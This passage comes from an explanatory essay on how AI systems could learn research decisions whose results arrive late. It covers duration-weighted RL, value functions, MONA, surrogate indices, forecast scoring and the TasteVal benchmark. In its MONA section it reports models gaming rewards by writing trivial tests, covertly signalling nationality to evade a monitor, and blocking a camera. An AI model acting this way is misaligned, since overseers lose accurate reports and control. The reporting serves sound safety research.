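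Yet reinforcement learning has been very successful. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* suggests this is because most of what a model learns from predicting text is unrelated to the task at hand, whereas the single bit from a verdict is entirely about the task. A model that is already close to success after pretraining needs few such bits, and can improve noticeably in as few as ten training steps. Ord acknowledges much of this, and warns that the argument gives an upper limit on learning but doesn't show how close any method comes to it. A graded score can also carry more than one bit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

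Both accounts imply that late verdicts are better for improving an ability the model nearly has than for building a new one. The agent with the training recipe already knows a good deal about training data from its reading. But if the best recipe for its successor differs from anything it has read, a handful of verdicts a year will not be enough for it to find that recipe.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. A developer scores each finished project, and the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of them fall within 10 points of the average. One of two options is truly worth 1 point more than the other. The developer wants a test that finds a difference of this size 80% of the time (its power) and that announces a difference between two equally good options only 5% of the time. The number of trials each option needs is

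*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 1² ≈ 1,570,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. Two options need about 3,140 trials. If the developer can run 100 at a time and each takes three months, the answer arrives after nearly eight years.

A standard deviation of 10 is plausible, since 400 other yes-or-no choices, each worth 1 point and each going either way half the time, would produce that much variation. The formula squares both the noise and the effect, so a decision worth 10 points would need only 16 trials per option. If the developer could hold enough of the other choices fixed to halve the noise, the 1-point decision would need about 390. A system can therefore learn about its big decisions from late outcomes, but it learns very little about the small ones, which may account for much of the progress in AI research.

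The eight years may overstate the problem, because a developer has to choose one option anyway and can go with whichever is ahead. The better option leads about 69% of the time after one round, with 50 trials of each, and about 84% of the time after a year. That is better than guessing, but a developer who relied on a statistically significant result from the first round would overestimate the difference, because only a gap of at least 3.9 points would qualify, nearly four times the true gap.

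The other reason is that reinforcement learning does not evaluate decisions one at a time. If the agent varied all 400 choices at random in every trial, the same 3,140 outcomes would give an estimate for each choice. This works only if the choices do not depend much on each other, the condition Minsky attached to dividing up credit. The trials would still take eight years, and the developer would have replaced the system many times by then.

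### Quick results crowd out slow ones

The example assumes that every trial takes equally long. When some decisions produce results sooner than others, training can favor them, even if the decisions with later results are better.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) observed this in a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained separately on each of 12 tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. The model wrote a program that trained a predictor, and the predictor's score on held-out data became the reward. Training took one to three days per task on eight graphics processors. One task was to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed. During training on this task, the model's programs came to run much faster, until almost all of them used logistic regression, a simple method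 that ran in less than a second and scored 0.64. A random forest, a slower method, scored 0.65.

Such training runs many copies of the model at once and updates the weights whenever enough of them have finished, so quick actions supply more results than equally likely slow ones. Suppose the model chooses an action with probability *π* and the action takes time Δ*t*. Over a period *T*, the learning algorithm receives about *π* · *T* / Δ*t* results from it. If the model is equally likely to write a one-second program and a hundred-second one, the algorithm gets a hundred results from the quick program for each one from the slow program, and the quick program has a hundred times the influence on the weights. Very slow programs may also hit a time limit and return nothing.

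Yang and colleagues multiplied each update by the action's duration, which cancels the Δ*t*, and proved that on average the corrected update points in the right direction. With this weighting the model found slower and better solutions, such as gradient boosting, and its best solutions improved by 3.85% on average. Running times still fell during training, because good programs on these tasks also tend to be fast. (The small model eventually beat a much larger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 22% on average, but that figure reflects the whole training method, of which the weighting was one part.)

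An improvement of 3.85% is modest, and these delays ranged from seconds to minutes. The range could be much wider in a self-improving system. If the agent can test a new prompt in an hour but has to wait three months to learn whether a change to the training data helped, it could collect about 2,000 results on prompts for each result on data. Without weighting, it would learn to spend its time on prompts. Weighting corrects this bias by counting each data result 2,000 times as much, but it also amplifies the effect of luck on that result, and the agent still has few data results to learn from.

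### The case that long horizons cost little

Some mathematical results suggest that long tasks need not be much harder to learn than short ones. In 2018 Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes a system needs to learn a task must grow in proportion to the horizon (the number of steps in an episode), even if the total reward always lies between 0 and 1. In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) disproved this for tasks with a limited number of actions and states (the situations the system can be in). They showed that the number of episodes need only grow with the logarithm of the horizon, or a power of that logarithm.

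The method records what followed each time the system took a given action in a given state. To evaluate an untried strategy, it simulates an episode from these records. It looks up what the strategy would do in the first state, takes an unused record of what that action led to, moves to the resulting state and repeats. A record from step 3 of one episode can be used at step 900 of another. Longer episodes make evaluation only slightly harder because they also produce more records.

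The number of episodes needed under the bound of Wang, Du and colleagues grows roughly as *S*⁵*A*⁴/*ε*³, where *S* is the number of states, *A* is the number of actions and *ε* is the allowed shortfall from the best possible strategy. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, reduced this to about *SA*/*ε*² + *S*²*A*/*ε*, with a method that is also fast to compute. The first term matches the number of episodes needed for problems that last only one step. With 10 states, 5 actions and *ε* = 0.1, the older bound is about 60 billion episodes and the newer one 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. It makes little difference to either bound whether an episode has ten steps or ten thousand.

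In both of these papers the system sees a reward at each step, but there are also encouraging results for learning from a single final verdict. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) showed that a system can learn from one pass/fail label per episode if the labels follow a formula whose form it knows. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that if the data cover the relevant situations well enough, learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data, as episodes get longer, than learning from a score for every step.

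Without favourable conditions, learning from the outcome alone can take exponentially more episodes than learning from a reward at each step. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with only two steps, in which the gap grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) considers processes in which every stage blurs the difference between good and bad work at earlier stages, so that a fraction *η* of the signal survives each stage. With *η* = 0.85, final tests on 10,000 silicon wafers can reveal faults up to about 47 stages back. By the same formula, ten times as many wafers would extend this by only 14 stages. It is uncertain how far this applies to research, because the effects of some early decisions do not fade. For instance, the worked solutions shape the successor's weights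 directly, whatever the agent does afterwards.

A long horizon does not by itself make learning difficult, so self-improvement need not be slow just because research projects have many steps. But research decisions probably do not meet the conditions that make learning over long horizons easy.

Records can be reused only when the same states recur. AlphaEvolve's kernel comes close, because the same matrix shapes recur. Each project to build a successor starts from a new model, new code and often new chips, so the exact state never recurs. The developer could make states recur by describing them more coarsely, for example as "the small model got better at mathematics and worse at prose". But a coarse description leaves out things that affect the outcome, and the records may then mislead the developer, as the unnoticed learning rate did.

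The finding that a long horizon adds little difficulty also assumes that the same action in the same state has the same chances of success at every step. Zhang, Ji and Du note that if these chances can change between steps, the added difficulty inevitably grows with the horizon. The chances would keep changing in a self-improving system, because the system's abilities affect whether an experiment works.

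A developer can easily bound the total reward by rescaling any score to lie between 0 and 1, but noticing a decision that contributes little to that total requires a small accuracy *ε*. If a decision contributes a thousandth of the total, the developer needs an *ε* of about 0.001, which raises the number of episodes in the example from 10,000 to roughly 50 million. The theorems also leave out how long each episode takes. Even 10,000 episodes of three months each, with 100 running at once, would take 25 years.

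Developers may be avoiding the problem more than solving it. In his 2025 Interconnects essay *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Nathan Lambert observes that reinforcement learning usually depends on many repeated or parallel attempts, and that harder problems allow fewer of them. His example of a system that handles long tasks is OpenAI's Deep Research, which can generate millions of tokens to answer one question. Lambert infers from OpenAI's brief description of the training that reinforcement learning made the model more reliable at the individual tasks in a long project, and that its ability to carry out the whole project comes from prompting it and letting it run for longer.

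## What can be scored before the outcome is known

If the agent learns too little from waiting to see how its successor performs, the developer can reward the agent based on something available sooner. This could be an estimate of how the project will end, an overseer's opinion of the plan, the result of a short experiment, the agent's skill at predicting other people's results, or the quality of its forecasts. Each is a proxy and depends on an assumption that can be fully checked only against late outcomes.

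### Learned value estimates

A value function estimates, partway through a task, how well the task will end. The standard way to learn one is temporal-difference learning. Each time the system moves from a situation *s* to the next one, *s*′, it shifts its estimate *V*(*s*) towards what it now believes:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α* [*r* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Here *r* is any reward received on the way, and *α* sets the size of the correction. The part in square brackets is the surprise, meaning how much better or worse things look than they did one step earlier.

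Suppose each project to build a successor passes through three stages and ends in success (1) or failure (0). The system has learned a chance of success for each stage from earlier projects. The latest project fails, and *α* is 0.1.

| Stage reached | Estimate | Next estimate or result | Surprise | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test went well | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.62 |
| Medium-sized run went well | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
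| Full run shows weak prose | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.27 |

The surprises add up to −0.6, the difference between the result and the first estimate, so the system has divided the late feedback among three steps. If training rewards each decision according to the surprise that follows it, the decisions between the small test and the medium-sized run earn credit even though the project failed, and those just before the full run get most of the blame. The system also makes the first two corrections before anyone knows the result.

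The estimates still have to come from finished projects. If all three had started at 0.5, the first success would have changed only the last estimate. The middle estimate would have changed after a second success, and the first estimate after a third. With four full runs a year, one after another, it would take nine months for any success to affect how the system values a small test.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, made the case for value functions in a 2025 interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Similarly, a model that finds after a thousand steps that an approach leads nowhere could immediately count this against the decision to try it. Patel objected that half-finished attempts vary so much that their value may be hard to learn, citing the Chinese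 company DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model. Sutskever thought this showed too little faith in deep learning, but he conceded that a system could learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly.

That concession does not weaken the case here, because saving time is what the developer needs. The chess example is less encouraging. Players know what a lost piece is worth because people have finished an enormous number of games under the same rules, but nobody has built more than a few dozen frontier models under similar conditions.

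The update also treats *V*(*s*′) as if it were a result, so an estimate that is too high at one stage makes the earlier ones too high. The error shows up when projects the system rated at 0.8 succeed much less than 80% of the time. Out of 20 such projects, the developer would expect about 16 successes, give or take two, so 12 would be a clear warning, but at four projects a year it takes five years to finish 20.

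### Judging the procedure

People often trust a plan before seeing its result. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organisation that was building tools for literature review, proposes supervising AI in this way. The developer breaks a long task into short subtasks that each make sense alone, and people demonstrate or grade each one. For example, an agent that reviews medical studies would earn credit for finding the relevant trials and discarding the biased ones, whether or not the patient later got better.

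Ought gives two reasons to supervise a system's process rather than its outcomes. Process supervision works for tasks whose outcomes are unavailable, such as forecasting over decades, and it leaves no outcome measure for the system to game. Ought also explains why training on outcomes may still displace it. A developer can nearly always improve a system more on any single measure by adjusting all its parts together, but the parts then lose their separate meanings. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained as a whole replaced earlier structured ones.

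The proposal requires people to know which procedures lead to good results. In mathematics they largely do, because a proof is valid only if each step is. OpenAI found that a reward model trained on judgements of individual steps in mathematics was much more reliable than one trained on final answers, but said it was unknown how far this extends to other fields. Much of AI research has no agreed procedure, and researchers often learn that a training method works long before they can explain why.

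Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a related idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning an agent learns to choose the action that maximises its immediate reward plus all the rewards it can expect later. Under MONA it maximises only

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward for action *a* in situation *s*, and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still act with the future in mind, but it learns to do so from the overseer's foresight and not from what later happened. It therefore gains nothing from an early step whose only purpose is to make a later reward easier to get.

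In the first of three experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The reward for the code depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, some of which had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on good held-out tests. The model trained with MONA was scored in the same way, but the reward for the code did not affect how it learned to write tests. Its measured reward was lower and its code was better.

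In the second experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. Its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without using nationality, whereas the MONA model's were about as accurate as they could be without it.

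This experiment provides little evidence about how much the overseer's approval contributes. The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still used its covert code. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third experiment tested the quality of the approval more directly, in a grid world where an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent could collect the reward for both. Agents that learned from rewards many steps ahead blocked the camera, and fully short-sighted ones did not. With random errors added to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all. Even when the errors were large, looking some intermediate number of steps ahead produced the intended behaviour.

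MONA loses performance wherever the outcome measure is right and the overseer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo to play it. The experiments do not measure this loss on a realistic task, and Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA for present systems, whose mistakes people can usually still detect. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step.

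If the research agent's overseer believes that more worked solutions always help, the agent will learn to propose more of them, and nothing in its training will correct the belief. The developer would notice the mistake only when recipes the overseer had rated highly kept producing ordinary successors.

Letting the overseer see results can improve its foresight, but the overseer then also rewards whatever inflated those results. In the loan experiment, the hidden code returned when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model went on to make. A learned value function carries a similar risk because it gets its estimates from outcomes. If trivial tests have led to high scores in the past, it will value trivial tests. A developer therefore has to choose between approval that learns from results and approval limited to what the overseer already understands.

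### Short experiments and surrogate measures

The agent's test of worked solutions on a small model is another kind of substitute. It measures a real effect, but not the one the developer wants. AI researchers routinely rely on such tests. In 2025 Ian Magnusson and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained models of several sizes on 25 datasets. When they compared pairs of datasets, the one that was better for models with 150 million parameters was also better for models with a billion parameters about 80% of the time. The small models were useful guides, but they were wrong about a fifth of the time for models less than seven times their size, and a frontier model is thousands of times their size.

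Economists have worked out when a short-term measure can replace a long-term one. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines two data sets. The first comes from an experiment and records several short-term results, called surrogates, for treated and untreated people. The second records the same surrogates and the long-term outcome, but not the treatment. Researchers use the second data set to predict the long-term outcome from the surrogates, and this prediction is the surrogate index. The difference in the index between treated and untreated people is an estimate of the treatment's long-term effect.

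In the simplest case, this means multiplying each score change by a weight and adding the results. Suppose worked solutions raise a small model's mathematics score by 4 points and lower its prose score by 2. In past models, each extra point in mathematics went with 0.5 more points of user satisfaction, and each extra point in prose with 0.8. The index changes by 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.8 = +0.4, so the agent should make the change, and its reward would reflect both the gain and the loss.

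The method needs three conditions. Nothing else may differ systematically between the treated and untreated groups, which a developer can arrange by assigning the change at random. The link between the surrogates and the outcome must be the same in the experiment as in the records. And the treatment may affect the outcome only through the surrogates. Statisticians call this last condition surrogacy and write it as

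*W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*.

Once we know the surrogates *S* and the background facts *X*, learning whether someone received the treatment *W* must not help us predict the long-term outcome *Y*. Smaller school classes might violate this condition, because they could raise later earnings by building social skills that test scores don't capture. Researchers can't detect the violation from any data if they never see the treatment and the final outcome together.

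Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California, using nine years of results from four places. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and used the other three places to learn how early employment was linked to later employment. Using only six quarters of data from Riverside, their estimate came close to the programme's true long-term effect on employment there, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from direct measurement. They suggest building a library of surrogates that have worked for particular kinds of programme.

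Internet companies have more experience than anyone with judging long-term effects from early results, since the largest run tens of thousands of experiments a year and cannot wait months for each. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. The experts agreed that an effect seldom changes from good to bad over time. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The experts also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate for a long-term effect, which is the early effect on the same measure.

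The exceptions are worrying for AI because several of them concern quality. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than the others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube showed some users fewer trashy videos, their viewing time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than that of users who had seen no change. A training change that makes a model's answers more immediately pleasing could similarly do harm that appears only later.

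A developer of AI models also has trouble learning which surrogates work, because the records from past models are confounded. For instance, more computing power improves both mathematics and user satisfaction, so the records would exaggerate the effect of mathematics alone on satisfaction. Sigerson and colleagues report that in a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, estimates from such non-experimental records were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. They prefer surrogates learned from long experiments, but this requires many experiments, and few platforms have enough. The developer with four full runs a year has almost none, and self-improvement keeps changing the system in which the surrogate has to predict the outcome.

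If the early tests were a failed surrogate for performance in use, successors with equal early scores would show a lasting difference in use. For example, if successors trained on worked solutions did worse in use than others with the same early scores, then the worked solutions affect something the tests miss.

### Past decisions with known results

Published AI research contains many thousands of decisions whose results are already known. A developer can hide these results from a model, ask it to predict them, and grade its predictions immediately.

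In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict which of two research ideas would score better on a set of benchmarks. They took pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for the same problem, and trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 of them. They also gave it a tool for finding related papers. It picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 new pairs, while strong models without this training did no better than chance. On a subset about language processing, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for human experts. It was also right about 64% of the time on unpublished ideas.

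The main danger in such work is leakage, where the known result reaches the model by some route other than judgement. A model that in 2026 correctly "predicts" that the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, would beat older designs has read about it. Wen and colleagues tested their system only on papers that appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended. That protects the test, but a developer also has to train on older results, and a model that has already read them can earn the reward by remembering. A search tool can also leak the result if it returns pages written after the decision.

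The description of an idea can also reveal the result. People who write up a method after it has worked tend to describe it with more care and confidence than the method it beat. This leakage may explain part of the drop from 77% to 64% on unpublished ideas, although those ideas may also have been harder to compare. Evaluators can detect leakage by looking for a similar drop on questions whose results did not exist anywhere when the model answered them.

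Some researchers use the research community's response in place of an experimental result. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Jingqi Tong and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to tell which of two papers received more citations, then uses it to reward a second model for its research ideas. Citations are plentiful and arrive years before anyone can assess a paper's full importance. But they also depend on fashion and on how well known the authors are, and a reward based on them teaches a model to propose ideas that other researchers will find attractive.

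*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models with the community more directly. Zhong, Xu and colleagues gave six language models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with what the same areas published in 2026. The models matched the researchers in broad directions but fell far short in concrete approaches. The comparison counts the community's choices as correct, even the ones that led nowhere, so a model could score low because it had a better idea.

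### Forecasts that resolve late or never

Before anyone tries a change, a developer can also ask the agent to estimate the probability that the change will help. A well-judged risk that fails then need not count as a mistake.

A proper scoring rule is a formula under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting an honest probability. The most common one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the agent thinks a change has a 70% chance of helping. If it reports 0.7, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it exaggerates and reports 0.9, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, which is worse. The rule removes any reason to oversell a proposal, but the score can't be calculated until the result is known.

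Consistency checks can find mistakes in an agent's forecasts before any outcome is known. Suppose the agent gives a 30% chance that the successor will write better prose than the current model, and a 40% chance that it will be better at both prose and mathematics. These estimates cannot both be right, because a successor that is better at both is also better at prose. The size of the mistake can be measured in money. Someone could buy from the agent, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the prose improves, and sell the agent, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if both improve. They would gain at least 10 cents whatever the outcome.

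| Successor | Prose ticket pays the bettor | Bettor pays on the other ticket | Bettor's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better at both | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Better at prose only | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
| Not better at prose | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |

The bettor wins at least ten cents whatever happens. In their work on consistency checks for language-model forecasters, Daniel Paleka and colleagues used guaranteed profits of this kind to measure inconsistency. They found that more consistent forecasters also tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved. But an agent rewarded for consistency could earn the reward without knowing anything. If it answers 50% to every yes-or-no question and works out combinations as if the questions were independent coin tosses, it will never contradict itself.

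Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 for questions that may never resolve, such as what would have happened under a different policy. Two groups of skilled forecasters work separately, and each forecaster earns a reward for coming close to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to be careful and well informed can usually best predict that median by carefully estimating the truth. In a trial on questions that did resolve, people paid this way were about as accurate as people paid by a proper scoring rule.

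The method fails when the groups share a mistake, because they then agree and are both rewarded. Two copies of one model would be especially likely to do this. Agreement between forecasters with different training and different sources is better evidence. The developer can also include some questions that resolve soon, without telling the forecasters which ones, to check whether those who agree are also right.

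### TasteVal: research decisions with quick results

Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth doing and at drawing the right conclusions. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured the part of it that concerns experiments, and used real results to do so. (TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic with a similar name, compares models with experts' preferences between research proposals.)

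*TasteVal* has eight tasks in AI research, including choosing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that no model can learn the answers, but they published one they had decided not to use. A researcher must select 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a very small model on the selection, and the score measures how well that model predicts good text in each language.

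The setup separates judgement from programming skill. The model under test acts as the researcher, describing experiments in words, reading the reports and deciding what to try next, but never writing experiment code. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, runs every experiment without knowing whether the researcher is a person or a model. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computation on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and last up to 120 hours in all. The researcher sees scores on one set of data, but the final score comes from a separate held-out test.

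Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts then attempted each task under the same limits, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best attempt on each task became the standard. If that attempt needed 40 hours of computation to reach a given score and a model needs 20 to reach the same score, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

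Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models tested, at 2.3. Its results were comparable to the best expert attempts with less than half the computation, and each attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as the average expert's ($282 against $9,123). The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because the multipliers differ greatly between tasks and there are only eight tasks. The model refused one task, but excluding that task for everyone gives almost the same figure. The highest multiplier among current models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so the recent acceleration is in how fast models reach a given score.

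Separating the roles does not seem to have distorted the result, since Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs itself and 0.84 with the separate coding agent. Cheating does not explain the result either, because none of the leading models' final submissions broke the rules. An automatic auditor read every attempt, and people confirmed what it flagged.

When results come back within hours, then, a model can already choose experiments at least as efficiently as good human researchers. For decisions of this kind, late outcomes are no obstacle, and a developer could use the scores directly as a reward. The progress came from competent use of known ideas. An AI reviewer classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a truly new component. (It found none among the experts' submissions either.)

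Several other results suggest slower decisions would be harder. In one test, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks and told the researcher only that a score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks, and the experts the models were compared with had seen their own scores. Both models responded by building their own surrogates. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data and tested on that, which often predicted the real score poorly.

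Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, and often put several training runs into one experiment. A researcher who can try again the same afternoon loses little time to a lucky result, but if each run takes three months, a lucky result may determine the next successor.

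Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main study. Guessing that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.61, in units of the typical change between experiments, and chance variation alone accounts for at least 0.21. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures, and on the current trend they will close 90% of it in late 2030. On *TasteVal* a wrong prediction wastes at most a few hours of computation. The agent with the training recipe has to rely far more on prediction, because it can check so few of its guesses.

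The unused task resembles that agent's decision about worked solutions, except that in *TasteVal* the small model is itself the goal, so its score is the outcome. The developer uses the small model only as a stand-in for the successor. An agent that became twice as efficient at improving small models would therefore improve successors faster only to the extent that the small model's score is a good surrogate.

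## Scoring decisions that are partly right

Even with a perfect forecast of a change's effects, a developer has to decide how much to reward it. Suppose the small model correctly predicts that the worked solutions will raise the successor's mathematics score by 4 points, lower its prose score by 2 and delay its release by a week. A surrogate index can combine these effects if everyone agrees on one later outcome as the goal, such as user satisfaction. Otherwise, the developer needs another way to turn them into a reward.

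### Ties, trade-offs and disagreements

People call a decision partly right in three situations, which need different treatment.

When several answers are equally good, a grader who compares each one with a single model answer will wrongly mark down those that differ from it. Grading answers by their results avoids this. AlphaEvolve, for example, measured how fast each rule made the kernel run, so two different rules that made it equally fast got the same score.

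When a decision involves a trade-off, an answer is good in some respects and bad in others. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. A single overall grade would hide this difference, so a developer who saw only the grade would not know which skill to train.

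Experts may disagree about how good an answer is because one of them has made a mistake, because they expect different results from the same experiment, or because they agree on every fact but care about different things.

A score of 5 out of 10 could describe any of these. More measurement helps when experts expect different results, but it doesn't resolve a trade-off. In the training recipe example, suppose the agent can get its worked solutions in three ways, and the developer knows exactly how each would turn out. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10. In each of the last three columns, the named criterion counts for 60% of the total and the other two for 20% each.

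| Source of the worked solutions | Speed | Low cost | Reliability | Equal weights | Mostly speed | Mostly cost | Mostly reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model on rented chips | 9 | 3 | 5 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Smaller, cheaper model | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Current model, checked by mathematicians | 3 | 5 | 9 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 7.0 |

Each option scores highest under some set of weights. The weights reflect what the developer wants the successor for, so experiments on the successor can't determine them. An agent trained on the total scores will also learn the weights. If cost counts for 60%, the agent will learn to choose smaller, cheaper models, even in projects where the developer would have paid for reliability.

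A weighted total can also be the wrong kind of rule. If a fourth option scored 5 on every criterion, no weights would make it the winner, because the other three options average more than 5 on each criterion, so at least one of them would always have a higher total. But each of those three scores a 3 on some criterion, so a developer who needs at least a 4 on every criterion should choose the fourth option.

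### Pass marks and partial credit

The simplest method is to give a reward only if the work meets a set threshold. This suits work that is useless unless all of it is right, such as a proof, and it gives the system nothing for an impressive-looking fragment. But the developer has to choose the threshold, and two nearly identical recipes may fall on opposite sides of it. A recipe that narrowly fails also gets the same reward as one that ruins the successor.

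Partial credit rewards each part of a task, so a system can score well by doing only the easy parts. Suppose a research project receives 0.3 for a sound plan, 0.3 for working code and 0.4 for a useful result. An ambitious project is certain to have a sound plan, but its code has a 50% chance of working and its result has a 20% chance of being useful, so its expected reward is 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.53. A routine project that is certain to have a sound plan and working code, but has no chance of a useful result, receives 0.6. Partial credit therefore favours the routine project, whereas a reward for useful results alone would favour the ambitious one. Like Minsky's division of credit, partial credit also fails where the parts help only in combination.

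Some graders mark each part of an answer separately and don't combine the marks. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, had thirty experts grade anonymous solutions to ten problems for correctness, exposition and attribution of earlier work. ProofCouncil, a system that academics built around OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten. Reviewers judged its citations adequate in seven solutions, against four for GPT-6 Astra alone, but still found much of the writing poor. A developer can use separate marks to see what to work on, but a gate or a reward needs a single verdict, so anyone choosing between two systems still has to decide how much weight to give each mark.

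First Proof also introduced negative marks, so that a system would score higher by giving no answer than by giving a wrong one. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and no answer earns nothing, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with *c* = 3 it is 75%. A developer can use *c* to set how sure the agent must be before it proposes a change. If *c* is too high, the agent will score highest by proposing nothing.

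### Comparing two options at a time

People often find it easier to say which of two proposals is better than to give each a mark. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard formula for turning such choices into scores. Each option *i* has a hidden strength *s*ᵢ, and the probability that a judge prefers *i* to *j* is

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)).

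Software finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded choices. If one recipe is 1 unit stronger than another, judges should prefer it 73% of the time, and if it is 2 units stronger, 88% of the time. Most reward models that developers train on human preferences use this formula. Chess ratings use it on a different scale, and so does *TastyBench*. It asks a model to choose between pairs drawn from 38 papers on reinforcement learning, computes an Elo rating for each paper, and compares the ranking with how quickly the papers gathered citations.

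Comparing two options removes some scoring errors. For example, a judge who adds two points to every score still ranks the options correctly. For the same reason, comparison can't reveal that both options are bad, so a gate that accepts changes based only on which option is better needs the current system as one of the two.

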